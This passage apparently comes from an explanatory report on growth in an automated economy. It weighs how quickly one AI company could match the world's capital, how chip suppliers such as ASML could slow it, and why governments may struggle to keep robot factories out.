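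Trade would help a small country most, because its purchases would barely affect prices. But in the two-good example, cheap imports reach their limit when the automated economy is only about 7% of the size of the human economy. The automated economy must then double almost four more times to match the human economy, while producing a growing share of the equipment it needs itself.

Forethought estimates how fast those doublings would have to be for a single AI company to match the rest of the world's capital. Suppose the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would need nearly nine doublings, or about one a month. At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years. Only part of the world's capital is useful for expansion, but even if that part were a tenth, the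 company would have to double its capital every seven weeks.

Existing suppliers could slow it down further. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI company could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for it and build its own lithography machines within six months. Davidson expected this to take longer, because ASML's factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build, and ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in its employees' heads. ASML could also wait a few months and make a deal with the second-best AI company.

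Davidson still thought it unlikely that one company could do this, but more likely than when he first wrote. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI could develop tiny self-reproducing machines within three months at between 5% and 50%. Without such a breakthrough, a lead of a few months would be too short.

### Competition to host the factories

Governments could also slow growth by restricting robots and construction at home. Binder doubts that this would stop growth, because companies could build automated factories almost anywhere and he expects that some government would allow them. If one American state banned the factories, companies would build them in a neighboring state. If the United States and China both held back, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

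Shulman made a similar argument in his interview with 80,000 Hours. The United Arab Emirates has already attracted business by offering favourable rules, and he expects it would accept robot factories if they could raise its income a hundredfold. After a slower start, an increase of that size would take about seven years at one doubling a year. Its success would put pressure on stricter countries to change their rules.

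Many governments have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops for decades, but Shulman thinks these are poor precedents for how governments would treat automated industry. France could not supply the whole world with cheap nuclear electricity, and no country became militarily helpless because it had too few nuclear power stations. An automated economy, by contrast, could export its products everywhere and make weapons on an enormous scale.

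Permissive countries would still need robots, chips and machine tools to begin with, and only a few countries make the most advanced ones. If those countries refused to sell, they could delay the factories by years. They would also have time to react, because a country with 0.5% of world output would need almost eight doublings to match what the whole world produces today. But a ban would have to last, and every supplier would give up large profits.

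Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow down, for example by letting the economy double every year instead of every month. Each would have to trust that the others were not secretly going faster. There is little sign of such cooperation yet. In May 2026 the Washington research institute CSIS wrote, in a summary on its page for *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, that a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had shown how little progress the United States and China had made on AI and export controls.
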